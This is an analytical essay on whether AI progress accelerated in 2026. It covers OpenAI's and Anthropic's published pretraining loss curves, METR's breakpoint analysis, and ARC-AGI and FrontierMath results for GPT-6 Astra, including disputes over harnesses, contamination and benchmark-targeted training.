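As late as December 2025, Marcus called language models a "dress rehearsal" for AGI (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, 2025). On the day GPT-6 Astra came out, he called it pretty impressive (Marcus, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). He found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product created and used symbolic world models, which he had advocated for nearly a decade.

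He was referring to an analysis by ARC Prize, the organization that runs ARC-AGI. While playing an unfamiliar game, Astra kept compact notes on the current level, the position of a hub and the lengths of mechanisms, and worked out what each control did. These notes are symbolic in Marcus's sense because they name objects and their properties and remain available while the model works out its next move.

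Astra's notes support his long-held claim that good reasoning needs explicit symbols. But he has also said that scaling won't produce such reasoning by itself, so AI needs something more. If Astra learned to write these notes through pretraining and reinforcement learning, that is evidence against this second claim. It would also fit Sutton's hope for systems that discover things for themselves. The theorems about chains of thought help explain why a network of fixed depth would benefit from taking notes.

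Marcus can answer that his target was "pure scaling", not a system with reinforcement learning, tools and a harness. That is partly fair, but many supporters of scaling count reinforcement learning as part of it. The harness is harder for them to count as scaling, because people write it and changing it made a large difference to Astra's score. Nobody can tell how much of the symbolic machinery came from training without knowing what the harness supplied and what the model did by itself.

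Mathematics raises the same problem, because Lean, the program that checks many of the new proofs, is a symbolic system that people built. After OpenAI released hundreds of results in October, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the new system could be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or just "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data". He complained that OpenAI had not said how often the model failed or whether it had worked back and forth with Lean.

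Three days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372, or roughly 9%. Only 42% of these results came with a complete Lean certificate, so the model could apparently produce results without a full Lean check, although OpenAI may have used Lean heavily in training.

A proof checker such as Lean can only verify a proof, so something else has to find it. If Lean served only to reward correct proofs during training, the resulting skill is in the network, and supporters of scaling can reasonably claim the success. If the model still needs Lean to solve problems after training, the combination is a neurosymbolic system of the kind Marcus recommends. OpenAI could distinguish these cases by testing the same model on new problems with and without Lean.

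Marcus thinks the key question about Astra is how robust its world models are. He expects it to do best where a program can check the answers and to have many problems with open-ended real-world work. He also wants to see it try the ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, bet on at the end of 2024. As of September 2026, he knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of them.

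## Whether pretraining has slowed: the loss record from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2

Until November 2026, people outside the leading companies argued about whether pretraining had slowed without knowing how far the loss had fallen. They had benchmark scores, which reflect both pretraining and everything developers do afterwards. On November 22, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 base models it had trained since GPT-3.5, and on December 4 Anthropic published its own pretraining loss curve.

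### Scores on OpenAI's own code

OpenAI tested every model on the same sample of its own codebase, which it had kept out of training, a kind of test it had relied on for some time. *GPT 4.5* quotes members of that model's team, who call the internal codebase "a very good held out" because it has never been public, and joke that "a model is its monorepo loss". (A monorepo is one repository that holds all of a company's code.) A model can't have memorized code that was never on the internet, so contamination is less of a worry than with public benchmarks.

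The losses below come from overfeed.news and oaoage, and the perplexities follow from them.

| Base model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 |

On average, GPT-4 was about as uncertain as someone choosing between two and a half equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to a choice between slightly more than two. These perplexities are much lower than the floor of 5.4 that the 2022 scaling law gives for its training text, mainly because code is so repetitive. Once a programmer has opened a bracket or named a variable, much of what follows is easy to guess.

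The small difference between 2.48 and 2.14 compounds with each token. The model at 0.76 assigns a 100-token function about three million times the probability that GPT-4 does, because their losses differ by 0.15 per token and *e* to the power of 15 is about 3.3 million. Compressing the function would take about 131 bits with GPT-4 and 110 with the newer model.

### Nearly three flat years, then a steep fall

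The loss fell by only 0.008 between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o3 in April 2025. Mowshowitz finds little difference even between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The exception is GPT-4.5, which was larger.

A flat loss can mean that a company did little new pretraining, not necessarily that pretraining had stopped working. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, probably because OpenAI built both on the same base model or on very similar ones. New products built this way leave the loss unchanged, even if a larger pretraining run would have lowered it. When OpenAI trained a much bigger model, the loss fell.

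The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, so OpenAI took until 2026 to return to the level it had reached in February 2025. The loss then dropped below 0.8, and Mowshowitz notes a further gap between GPT-6.2 and an unreleased internal OpenAI model.

To measure the change, Cotra and Denain, writing with Tom Cunningham for METR, plotted the losses against release dates, leaving out the internal model, and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The fitted loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

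The figure of 7.1 is less certain than the existence of a break. With 13 models, the figure depends a lot on how one draws the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR gives a range of roughly four to ten times. The first line also averages over two quite different periods. The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, as much as the line falls in three and a half years, and then barely changed for a long time.

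Another way to estimate the pace is to count only models that set a new record. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the record fell by 0.034 in 23 months. From GPT-4.5 to the model at 0.76, which existed by late November 2026, it fell by 0.116 in at most 21 months. The second decline was nearly four times as fast, around the bottom of METR's range. That acceleration is still large, but about half that in the headline figure.

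### Why a slowdown was the natural forecast

*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes a power law under which loss should fall a little more slowly each year if a company multiplies its compute by the same factor every year. For loss to start falling several times faster, either the company's compute or the efficiency with which it uses that compute has to grow much faster than before.

How much faster depends on the floor, or irreducible loss. With the 2022 law's exponents, ten times the compute, divided well between model size and data, removes about 30% of the loss above the floor. The floor for OpenAI's code is unknown, but Pachocki expects to reach 0.68, so he must believe the floor is lower. The table uses four possible values for the floor. "Effective compute" is compute multiplied by any gains in efficiency from better data and methods.

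| Assumed floor | Loss predicted for GPT-4.5, at ten times GPT-4's compute | Effective compute needed to go from 0.90 to 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.73 | 6 times |
| 0.50 | 0.79 | 17 times |
| 0.60 | 0.82 | 60 times |
| 0.65 | 0.83 | 210 times |

GPT-4.5's actual loss was 0.876, worse than every prediction in the table. This suggests that the high loss was at least part of the reason the model disappointed OpenAI's staff. Insiders at the time blamed a shortage of suitable text, which would have raised the loss.

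This calculation is rough, though, because the exponents come from models that another company trained in 2022 on different text, and the tenfold figure for compute is an estimate. The GPT-4.5 team also said they could predict test loss, so OpenAI may have had its own scaling law for code, with a shallower slope, and GPT-4.5 may have followed it. But a shallower slope would make the fall in loss in 2026 harder to explain, because the same increase in effective compute would lower the loss by less.

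### Whether the measurement is at fault

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a good deal about AI scaling, worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artifact of how the company took its measurements. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

OpenAI changed the tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer one has a larger vocabulary, which tends to cut text into fewer, longer tokens that are each harder to guess. If the code came out 3% shorter in tokens, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score 0.938 instead of 0.91. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the flat stretch understates progress, and GPT-4.5 did better than its score suggests. But the switch came in 2024, so it can't have caused a break in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

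OpenAI also acknowledges that the held-out sample is small, so the difference between 0.904 and 0.902 can be ignored. But the sample's size is unlikely to explain a fall of 0.14, because every model was tested on the same text, and a few odd files would have made the test easier or harder for all of them.

Ord's more serious objection is that the test consists entirely of code, which developers have increasingly emphasized in training recent models. A model trained on more code will predict code better, but may be no better at predicting a legal brief. For the same reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, did not measure loss on one fixed sample of text. They were comparing models trained on different collections of text and judged that this measure would be unfair, so they used scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead.

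Ivanov has some evidence against the objection. He measured the losses of open models on code, web pages and miscellaneous text, all published after the models' training data ended, and the three losses rose and fell together. Each was an average over three datasets, so the result suggests that loss on code in general tracks loss on other text. But the agreement was sometimes weaker on single datasets, and OpenAI's test is a single dataset from a single company. If OpenAI sharply increased the share of code in its training text just before GPT-5.3, Ivanov's results for open models would not show it.

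The simplest check would be for OpenAI to run the same 13 models on new text of other kinds, such as news articles or court opinions, and report bits per character, which don't depend on the tokenizer. If the break still appeared, all of these explanations would fail. For now, an emphasis on code could plausibly account for some of the steepness, but it seems unlikely to account for all of it, since over the same months OpenAI moved to its largest training run and its models' mathematical results improved greatly.

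### A backlog of research and chips

In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) gives the most deflationary explanation that accepts the measurements. gw proposes that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements and its data centers kept growing. OpenAI then fixed whatever had gone wrong and used the accumulated improvements and computing capacity all at once. Greg Brockman described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition, and METR's breakpoint falls within weeks of that date. gw guesses that five or six months separated Spud from the base model of GPT-6.2. The largest training runs usually take three or four months, so there was time for one or more further increases in size.

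gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true, but calls it the null hypothesis, the ordinary explanation that any more exciting one has to beat, and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out.

Patel and Han's experiment lets us estimate whether a backlog would be big enough. They took the best publicly known training recipe and the best public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. Over that period, better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were nearly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient, or 1.9 times a year. At that pace, two years of saved-up research would make training about 3.5 times as efficient.

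Hardware would contribute more than research. Vladimir Nesov estimates that the largest training systems became about 12 times as powerful between 2024 and 2026. Multiplying the gains from research and hardware gives roughly 40 times the effective compute. That is enough to explain the fall in loss from 0.90 to 0.76 if the floor is 0.50, but not if it is 0.60. So gw's explanation works without an unusual burst of discovery, provided that OpenAI's code is fairly predictable in principle.

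The efficiency figure is the weakest part of this estimate. Patel and Han trained their models with at most 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of what GPT-4.5 took. They suspect that careful selection of text matters less for very large models, which can absorb poor text along with the good. They also think better training recipes helped mainly by preventing failures that would have made huge training runs impossible. Those failures don't occur in small runs, so a small experiment can't measure this benefit. OpenAI's private methods may also have improved faster or slower than the public ones.

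gw's reading and Pachocki's expectations lead to different forecasts. A backlog can be used only once, so if gw is right, the loss should soon fall more slowly, at whatever pace new chips and new research allow. Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. At the rate METR fitted, OpenAI would go from 0.76 to 0.69 in five or six months. A new model at that level by the middle of 2027 would be hard to attribute to saved-up work from 2024, whereas a year spent around 0.74 would be about what gw's account predicts.

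### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's loss record is a partial check on all this, because OpenAI's backlog and test set can't have affected it. Kaplan published the curve as a reply to Pachocki. Anthropic also measured the loss on its own code, so only the slope of its curve can be compared with OpenAI's, not the level.

According to Techkoll, METR added a comparison to its November analysis after the curve came out. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear. METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

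This is roughly what we would expect if gw's explanation is right. A company that used its improvements as it found them would have no backlog, so its loss curve would bend more gently. A general slowdown in pretraining between 2023 and 2025 also looks doubtful, since one of the two companies apparently didn't slow down. But a backlog at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic sped up at all. Newer chips could have helped both companies, as could AI systems that now do part of the research, and two curves of loss against date are not enough to separate these causes. More compute per run is probably not the main reason Anthropic sped up, since most of the models it released in 2026 took less compute than GPT-4.5.

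### Why the capability indices did not jump

If a lower loss makes models more capable, their test scores should rise noticeably faster when loss suddenly starts falling several times faster. GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 below GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher on Anthropic's capability index. At that rate, the fall from o3's loss to 0.76 should have added about 50 points. Epoch AI's similar index has lately risen by 16.6 points a year at the frontier, so 50 points would be about three years of progress if the two scales are comparable. No such jump has appeared, and METR finds no break in early 2026 in either Epoch AI's index or its own METR Capability Index.

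Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation in a December 5 research note, which Techkoll describes. They suggest that models differ both in how well they predict a single token, which the base model's loss measures, and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Someone taking an exam can do better by knowing more or by making better use of scrap paper. The capability indices let models write as much as they need, so they measure both abilities, while the loss measures only the first.

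Suppose, with invented numbers, that better use of tokens added 14 points to OpenAI's scores in 2025 and a lower loss added 2, and that in 2026 they added 5 and 11. The index would rise by 16 points in both years, so one could not tell from it that the main source of the gains had changed. The progress from GPT-4o to o3 at an almost constant loss shows that the 2025 part of this example is realistic.

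The second half is less certain because the explanation requires gains from longer thinking to have slowed at about the time gains from pretraining sped up, and by about the right amount, which would be something of a coincidence. METR says the note is unfinished, has had less review than its reports, and may not represent the whole organization's view.

Data for individual companies suggest that capability indices respond more to reasoning training than to loss. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of posts begun in 2024, finds that OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and its loss was flat. Anthropic's scores did the same in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. Neither acceleration coincides with the break in OpenAI's loss.

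Limits on what a model can do during a test also seem to matter. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three measures of capability sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, but a fourth, based on a programming benchmark that allows five attempts and no outside tools, did not. A direct test of METR's idea would require models to answer immediately or within a small fixed number of tokens. Scores under those conditions should show a clear break in early 2026. If they don't, either the fall in loss is specific to OpenAI's code or lower loss has become less valuable than it was between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

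### Progress at a constant loss

Ivanov's study of 19 open models estimates how fast models would improve if pretraining stood still, as in OpenAI's flat years. The models came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. At a constant loss, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year. That is 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models as a group (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

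So about half of the recent progress in open models would apparently have happened without any improvement in pretraining loss. Nineteen models over 18 months is a small sample, and Ivanov left out one of the largest, DeepSeek V4 Pro, because it didn't fit on the available machine. The result held up under most changes to the method. More drastic changes, such as using models from only one company, moved it further, but always within the margin of error.

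Ivanov did this work because Pachocki had proposed common limits on loss that companies would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. If the figure applied to the leading closed models, such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Kaplan doubts that loss would work well as the only limit. According to oaoage, he warns that developers could change the measured loss by altering how they set up training or format the test, and that they might turn to reinforcement learning instead, which could be more dangerous. Lorica, summarizing the same article, adds that developers could use the wait to find better ways to train. Ivanov gives an extreme example of loss and ability diverging. A model that never produces the letter Z has an infinite loss on any text that contains one, but could be arbitrarily capable in every other respect.

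OpenAI's history suggests that 52% may be too low for a company that has just found a new method. The 22-point rise from GPT-4o to o3, at almost the same loss, took eleven months. That rate is more than three times Ivanov's yearly figure for open models, if the two indices use similar units. Much of the rise came from introducing reasoning models, a step that OpenAI could take only once.

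## Whether reasoning benchmarks show the gaps closing

Benchmarks measure reasoning gaps more directly than pretraining loss, which doesn't show what reasoning problems a model has learned to solve. Researchers can choose problems that people solve and models fail, then give them to each new model. On the best-known tests of this kind, scores rose from near zero to nearly perfect between 2024 and 2026. Most of the improvement came after developers added reinforcement learning and more inference compute, and some of it may come from training aimed at the tests.

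### The tests and how people do on them

François Chollet's ARC-AGI series is the main example, because the ARC Prize foundation designs the tasks to be easy for people and hard for AI. In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for example by filling each closed shape with red. The solver has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, and none needs knowledge beyond what young children have, such as a grasp of objects, counting and basic shapes. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

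ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the first version's format but often combines several rules in one puzzle. People need about five minutes per puzzle, up from 30 seconds, according to ARC Prize's technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). ARC Prize tested the puzzles on more than 400 members of the public and kept only those that at least two people had solved. Even so, the average tester scored 60%, according to The Decoder.

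ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. A game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones and count for more. The score for each level depends on how many actions the player needs:

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

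Here *h* is the number of actions that a typical successful human tester used, and *a* is the number that the model used. A model that needs twice as many actions as the tester scores 25% for the level. A model that needs more than five times as many scores zero, because ARC Prize stops it at that limit.

ARC Prize often says that people can solve 100% of these games. The claim means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, not that most people would. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

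FrontierMath Tier 4, written for Epoch AI, originally had 48 research-level mathematics problems. Most people could not begin to solve them, so failing them is not a reasoning gap in the sense used here. The test does show how far models can get in a field where a program can check the answers.

### Scores from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra

Most of the earlier scores below come from ARC Prize and Epoch AI. The scores for the last two models come from OpenAI, except for Astra's lower score on ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize published. A dash marks a missing score.

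| Model | Release | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | FrontierMath Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | – | 0% | – | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 53% | 3% | – | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 65.7% | 9.9% | – | 13% (Pro) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | – | – | 0.2% | 38% (Pro) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% | 83.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9% | 97.6% |

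Small differences in this table mean little. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) treats any score below 5% on that test as noise, so o3 did not measurably beat GPT-4.5 there. The Pro versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 are separate, more expensive products, and the last two Tier 4 scores are from a revised set of problems. These caveats do not come close to explaining the overall rise.

### A new test each time models catch up

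Language models made little progress on ARC-AGI-1 for five years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4 scored only slightly higher. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that a preview version of o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much inference compute.

Three months later the foundation released ARC-AGI-2, and the best models again scored near zero. By early December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, the best commercial model ARC Prize had verified, had reached 37.6%, and by July 2026 Sol had passed 90%. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, no frontier model scored more than 0.5%. Astra reached the scores in the table six months later.

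Models beat each test faster than the one before, so the gap appears to be closing at an increasing rate, but each new version showed that earlier scores had overstated the models' ability. People who can work out the rule of a colored grid can usually learn a simple game too, whereas models that did well on the grids could barely get past the first level of the games.

The scores at launch are weaker evidence about how many gaps remain, because ARC Prize looks for tasks that current models can't do. Models will therefore score poorly on a new version however much they have improved since the last one. It is more informative to ask whether ARC Prize can still find such tasks. Chollet wrote in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when creating tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI becomes "simply impossible".

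ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself among the foundation's ideas for its next tests. Ordinary people can't do either in five minutes. The change may only mean that simple games are no longer useful as a test format, since the foundation also notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

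### The effect of size and the effect of reasoning training

ARC Prize concluded from o3's results that "you couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." This is a claim about larger pretraining runs, so the obvious model to test it on is GPT-4.5, which had about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute and no reasoning training.

ARC-AGI-2 scores can't settle whether scaling closes the gaps. eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* lists GPT-4.5 at 0%, but it also lists the reasoning models o3-mini at 0% and o1-pro at 1%. ARC-AGI-1 separated models better at the time. By May 2025, o3-mini had scored 34.5% on it, o1-pro 23.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 21.2%, all far above GPT-4o's 5%. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that models without extended reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, but gives no scores for them.

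The Epoch Capabilities Index allows a broader comparison because it covers all these models. The scores below are from Epoch AI's data of September 1, 2026.

| Model | Release | Reasoning model? | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | November 2024 version | No | 129 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 138 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | No | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Yes | 140 |
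| o1-mini | September 2024 | Yes | 137 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Yes | 142 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 143 |

V3 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are the cleanest pair for measuring the effect of reasoning training because both started from the same base model. R1 came out less than a month after V3 and scored about 7 points higher. GPT-4.5, which had a much larger pretraining run than GPT-4o, gained a similar 8 points or so over it, but R1's reasoning training was probably far cheaper. OpenAI's own reasoning training brought a larger gain, with o1 scoring 13 points above GPT-4o at the same pretraining loss. The small o1-mini roughly matched GPT-4.5 and came out five months earlier.

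GPT-4.5 scored about 2 points above the trend for models without reasoning training and 6 points below the trend for models with it. Size helped, but on this index it helped less than reasoning training did. The comparison can't separate the effects of reinforcement learning and inference compute, because reasoning models use more of both.

Some ARC-AGI-1 results isolate the effect of inference compute by testing the same model with different amounts of reasoning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that from low to medium reasoning effort, the released o3 rose from 41% to 53% and the smaller o4-mini rose from 21% to 42%.

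The drop from 75.7% for the preview of o3 to 53% for the released version is harder to interpret. The preview was a different model, used more inference compute, and had trained on 75% of the public ARC-AGI training puzzles. OpenAI said it had not trained the released o3 directly on ARC-AGI. Any of these differences could account for part of the drop.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. The dispute over which score to believe is mostly about memory and began before Astra's release.

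ARC Prize gave every model the same bare interface because it wanted to measure the model rather than the ingenuity of people who write software for particular games. The model received the grid, wrote a reply that ended in an action, and had access to its earlier replies on later turns. In an early test, one custom harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another.

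OpenAI objected in July 2026 that this interface handicapped its models. The models do much of their reasoning in private before they reply, and the interface discarded that reasoning after every action. A model might work out on move 40 that the blue key rotates a bridge, then have to work it out again on move 41 unless its visible reply had mentioned it. The interface also deleted the oldest moves once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters.

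OpenAI kept Sol's private reasoning and turned on compaction, which summarizes old material instead of deleting it. Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and used a sixth as many output tokens. When Astra came out, ARC Prize tested it with and without these changes at every level of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
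|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra gained almost nothing from extra inference compute when its memory was kept intact. On the standard harness, it scored much higher at maximum effort than at medium, probably because longer thinking helped it reconstruct what it had lost, though that doesn't explain why it did better with no reasoning than with a little. The run that kept its memory scored 99.9% and cost about $19,000, while the run on the standard harness scored 62.7% and cost $26,000.

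OpenAI has the stronger argument about fairness to the model. People who play these games remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and any developer can use the memory features, which contain nothing about the games. ARC Prize can reply that the standard harness let Astra write down anything it wanted to keep, and that a general intelligence should be able to play under those conditions. On that view, part of the missing 37 points reflects Astra's weakness at taking notes. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

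Comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% is harder to defend, because Sol's score comes from the standard harness. TNW made this comparison itself, as it admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still much higher than Sol's score. Sol's only score with the memory features on is 38.3% on the public games, which are a different set. ARC Prize's documents are inconsistent about which set is harder.

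TNW also reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, so Astra is not the only model that can finish the games with enough help, though it needed less. With its memory intact, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This surprised the foundation, which had expected people to stay more efficient even after models could finish the games.

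### FrontierMath and the proofs of 2026

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, or two or three problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved six problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in March 2026, and Astra reached 97.6% in September. OpenAI calls the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

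OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has 28 of the original 48 problems with their solutions, which is a reason to be suspicious of its models' scores. Epoch AI holds out the other 20. If OpenAI's access had helped its models, they should have done better on the 28 problems it has, but Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the held-out problems. With so few problems, this difference could be chance. Astra scored 97.6% overall, so it must have solved nearly all the held-out problems too, assuming the score covers them.

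Proofs of open conjectures avoid the problem of leaked answers, because nobody knew the answers. They also don't depend on a test-writer's idea of what is difficult. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem from the 1970s about networks of points and lines. The conjecture was that if a network stays connected when any one line is cut, one can always choose closed loops that together run along every line exactly twice.

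When OpenAI released Astra, it published two results about the gaps between prime numbers. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that number to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186. If the twin prime conjecture is true, the number can be lowered to 2. The other result concerns unusually large gaps, where Astra improved part of a formula that had stood for more than 80 years.

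Both models combined all three kinds of scaling, so the proofs don't show which kind was responsible. They also don't show how often models succeed, because a company chooses which problems to try and which successes to announce. And they are weak evidence that a model can solve easy problems. A mathematician who proves a great theorem can presumably follow a simple board game, but it isn't safe to assume the same of a model. In July 2026 Sol had solved a famous conjecture but was scoring 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, although the harness accounts for some of that.

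### Whether progress sped up

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI capabilities had accelerated on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks. It fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, another used separate lines for reasoning and other models, and a third was a line that could bend once. The other five steepen over time, ranging from a gentle logarithmic curve to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date.

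Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions, because a flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly. It fitted each curve to the earlier models, checked it against the following six months, then added another model and repeated this. The evidence for acceleration was strong on three of the four measures. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall. In that fit, reasoning models made a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the steepening curves predicted almost as well, so the study can't establish the exact shape of the acceleration.

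WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. This may be because developers have not emphasized the benchmark's conditions, such as the limit of five attempts, in reinforcement learning. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning best, so progress on other kinds of reasoning may not have sped up as much.

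According to a September 2026 update, reasoning models were gaining 14 points a year on the Capabilities Index, compared with 6 for other models. These rates don't show that reasoning models' ability was growing exactly 2.3 times as fast, because the index's units, like IQ points, depend on the statistical model that produces them. Nobody can show that the step from 130 to 140 is as large as the step from 150 to 160.

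The acceleration coincides only roughly with the arrival of reasoning models. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated it to April 2024, five months before OpenAI announced o1. A date estimated from a statistical fit could easily be off by a few months, but if this one is right, something else started the acceleration.

Data for individual companies strengthen the case that reasoning training caused the accelerations that nostalgebraist found at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. If better chips had caused them, the two would probably have happened closer together in time.

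There is less sign of a further acceleration in 2026. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend for METR's time horizon but well within the margin of error. OpenAI's president called Astra a "generational leap", but its score of 166 points was close to the trend line that Epoch AI fitted to models released up to June 2026, which gives about 165 for Astra's release date.

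### Contamination and training aimed at the tests

Ordinary contamination is unlikely to explain the ARC-AGI scores, because ARC Prize keeps the official test puzzles off the internet. But to test a company's model, ARC Prize has to send the puzzles to that company's servers. It bars companies from keeping the data, but concedes that some may leak over time.

Chollet and colleagues are more worried about a subtler problem, which is that developers can train models on imitations of the public puzzles. A developer can have a model write new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions with a program, and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, a private one may closely resemble those the model has trained on, even though the model has never seen it. Their best evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize sent it a puzzle as rows of numbers,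 without mentioning ARC-AGI or colors. In its reasoning, the model used the labels "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match ARC-AGI's color code.

The model had evidently learned a lot about ARC-AGI, but this doesn't show that its developer deliberately trained it for the test, because the public puzzles and many discussions of them are online. Chollet and colleagues can't tell whether the overfitting was deliberate or how much it raised scores. They also grant that a model must have some ability to adapt before practice on known puzzles can help it with unfamiliar ones.

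The foundation deliberately made ARC-AGI-3's private games different from the 25 public ones. This makes practice on the public games less useful, though a company could still generate thousands of varied games to train on. Informal evidence that OpenAI's models can handle new games comes from Ethan Mollick, who showed Sol winning a randomized challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended. However, one win isn't enough to show how reliably Sol learns new games, and the sequel may share a good deal with the original.

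Companies can also raise scores without more training. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, use the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. TNW reports that OpenAI changed five figures in its Astra announcement after publishing it, mostly in Astra's favor. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI said that scores often change in the last hours before a launch because companies are still adjusting the model, harness and grading. He thinks companies should explain any revision. These practices could easily reverse the order of two models a few points apart, but they couldn't raise a weak model's score to 95%.

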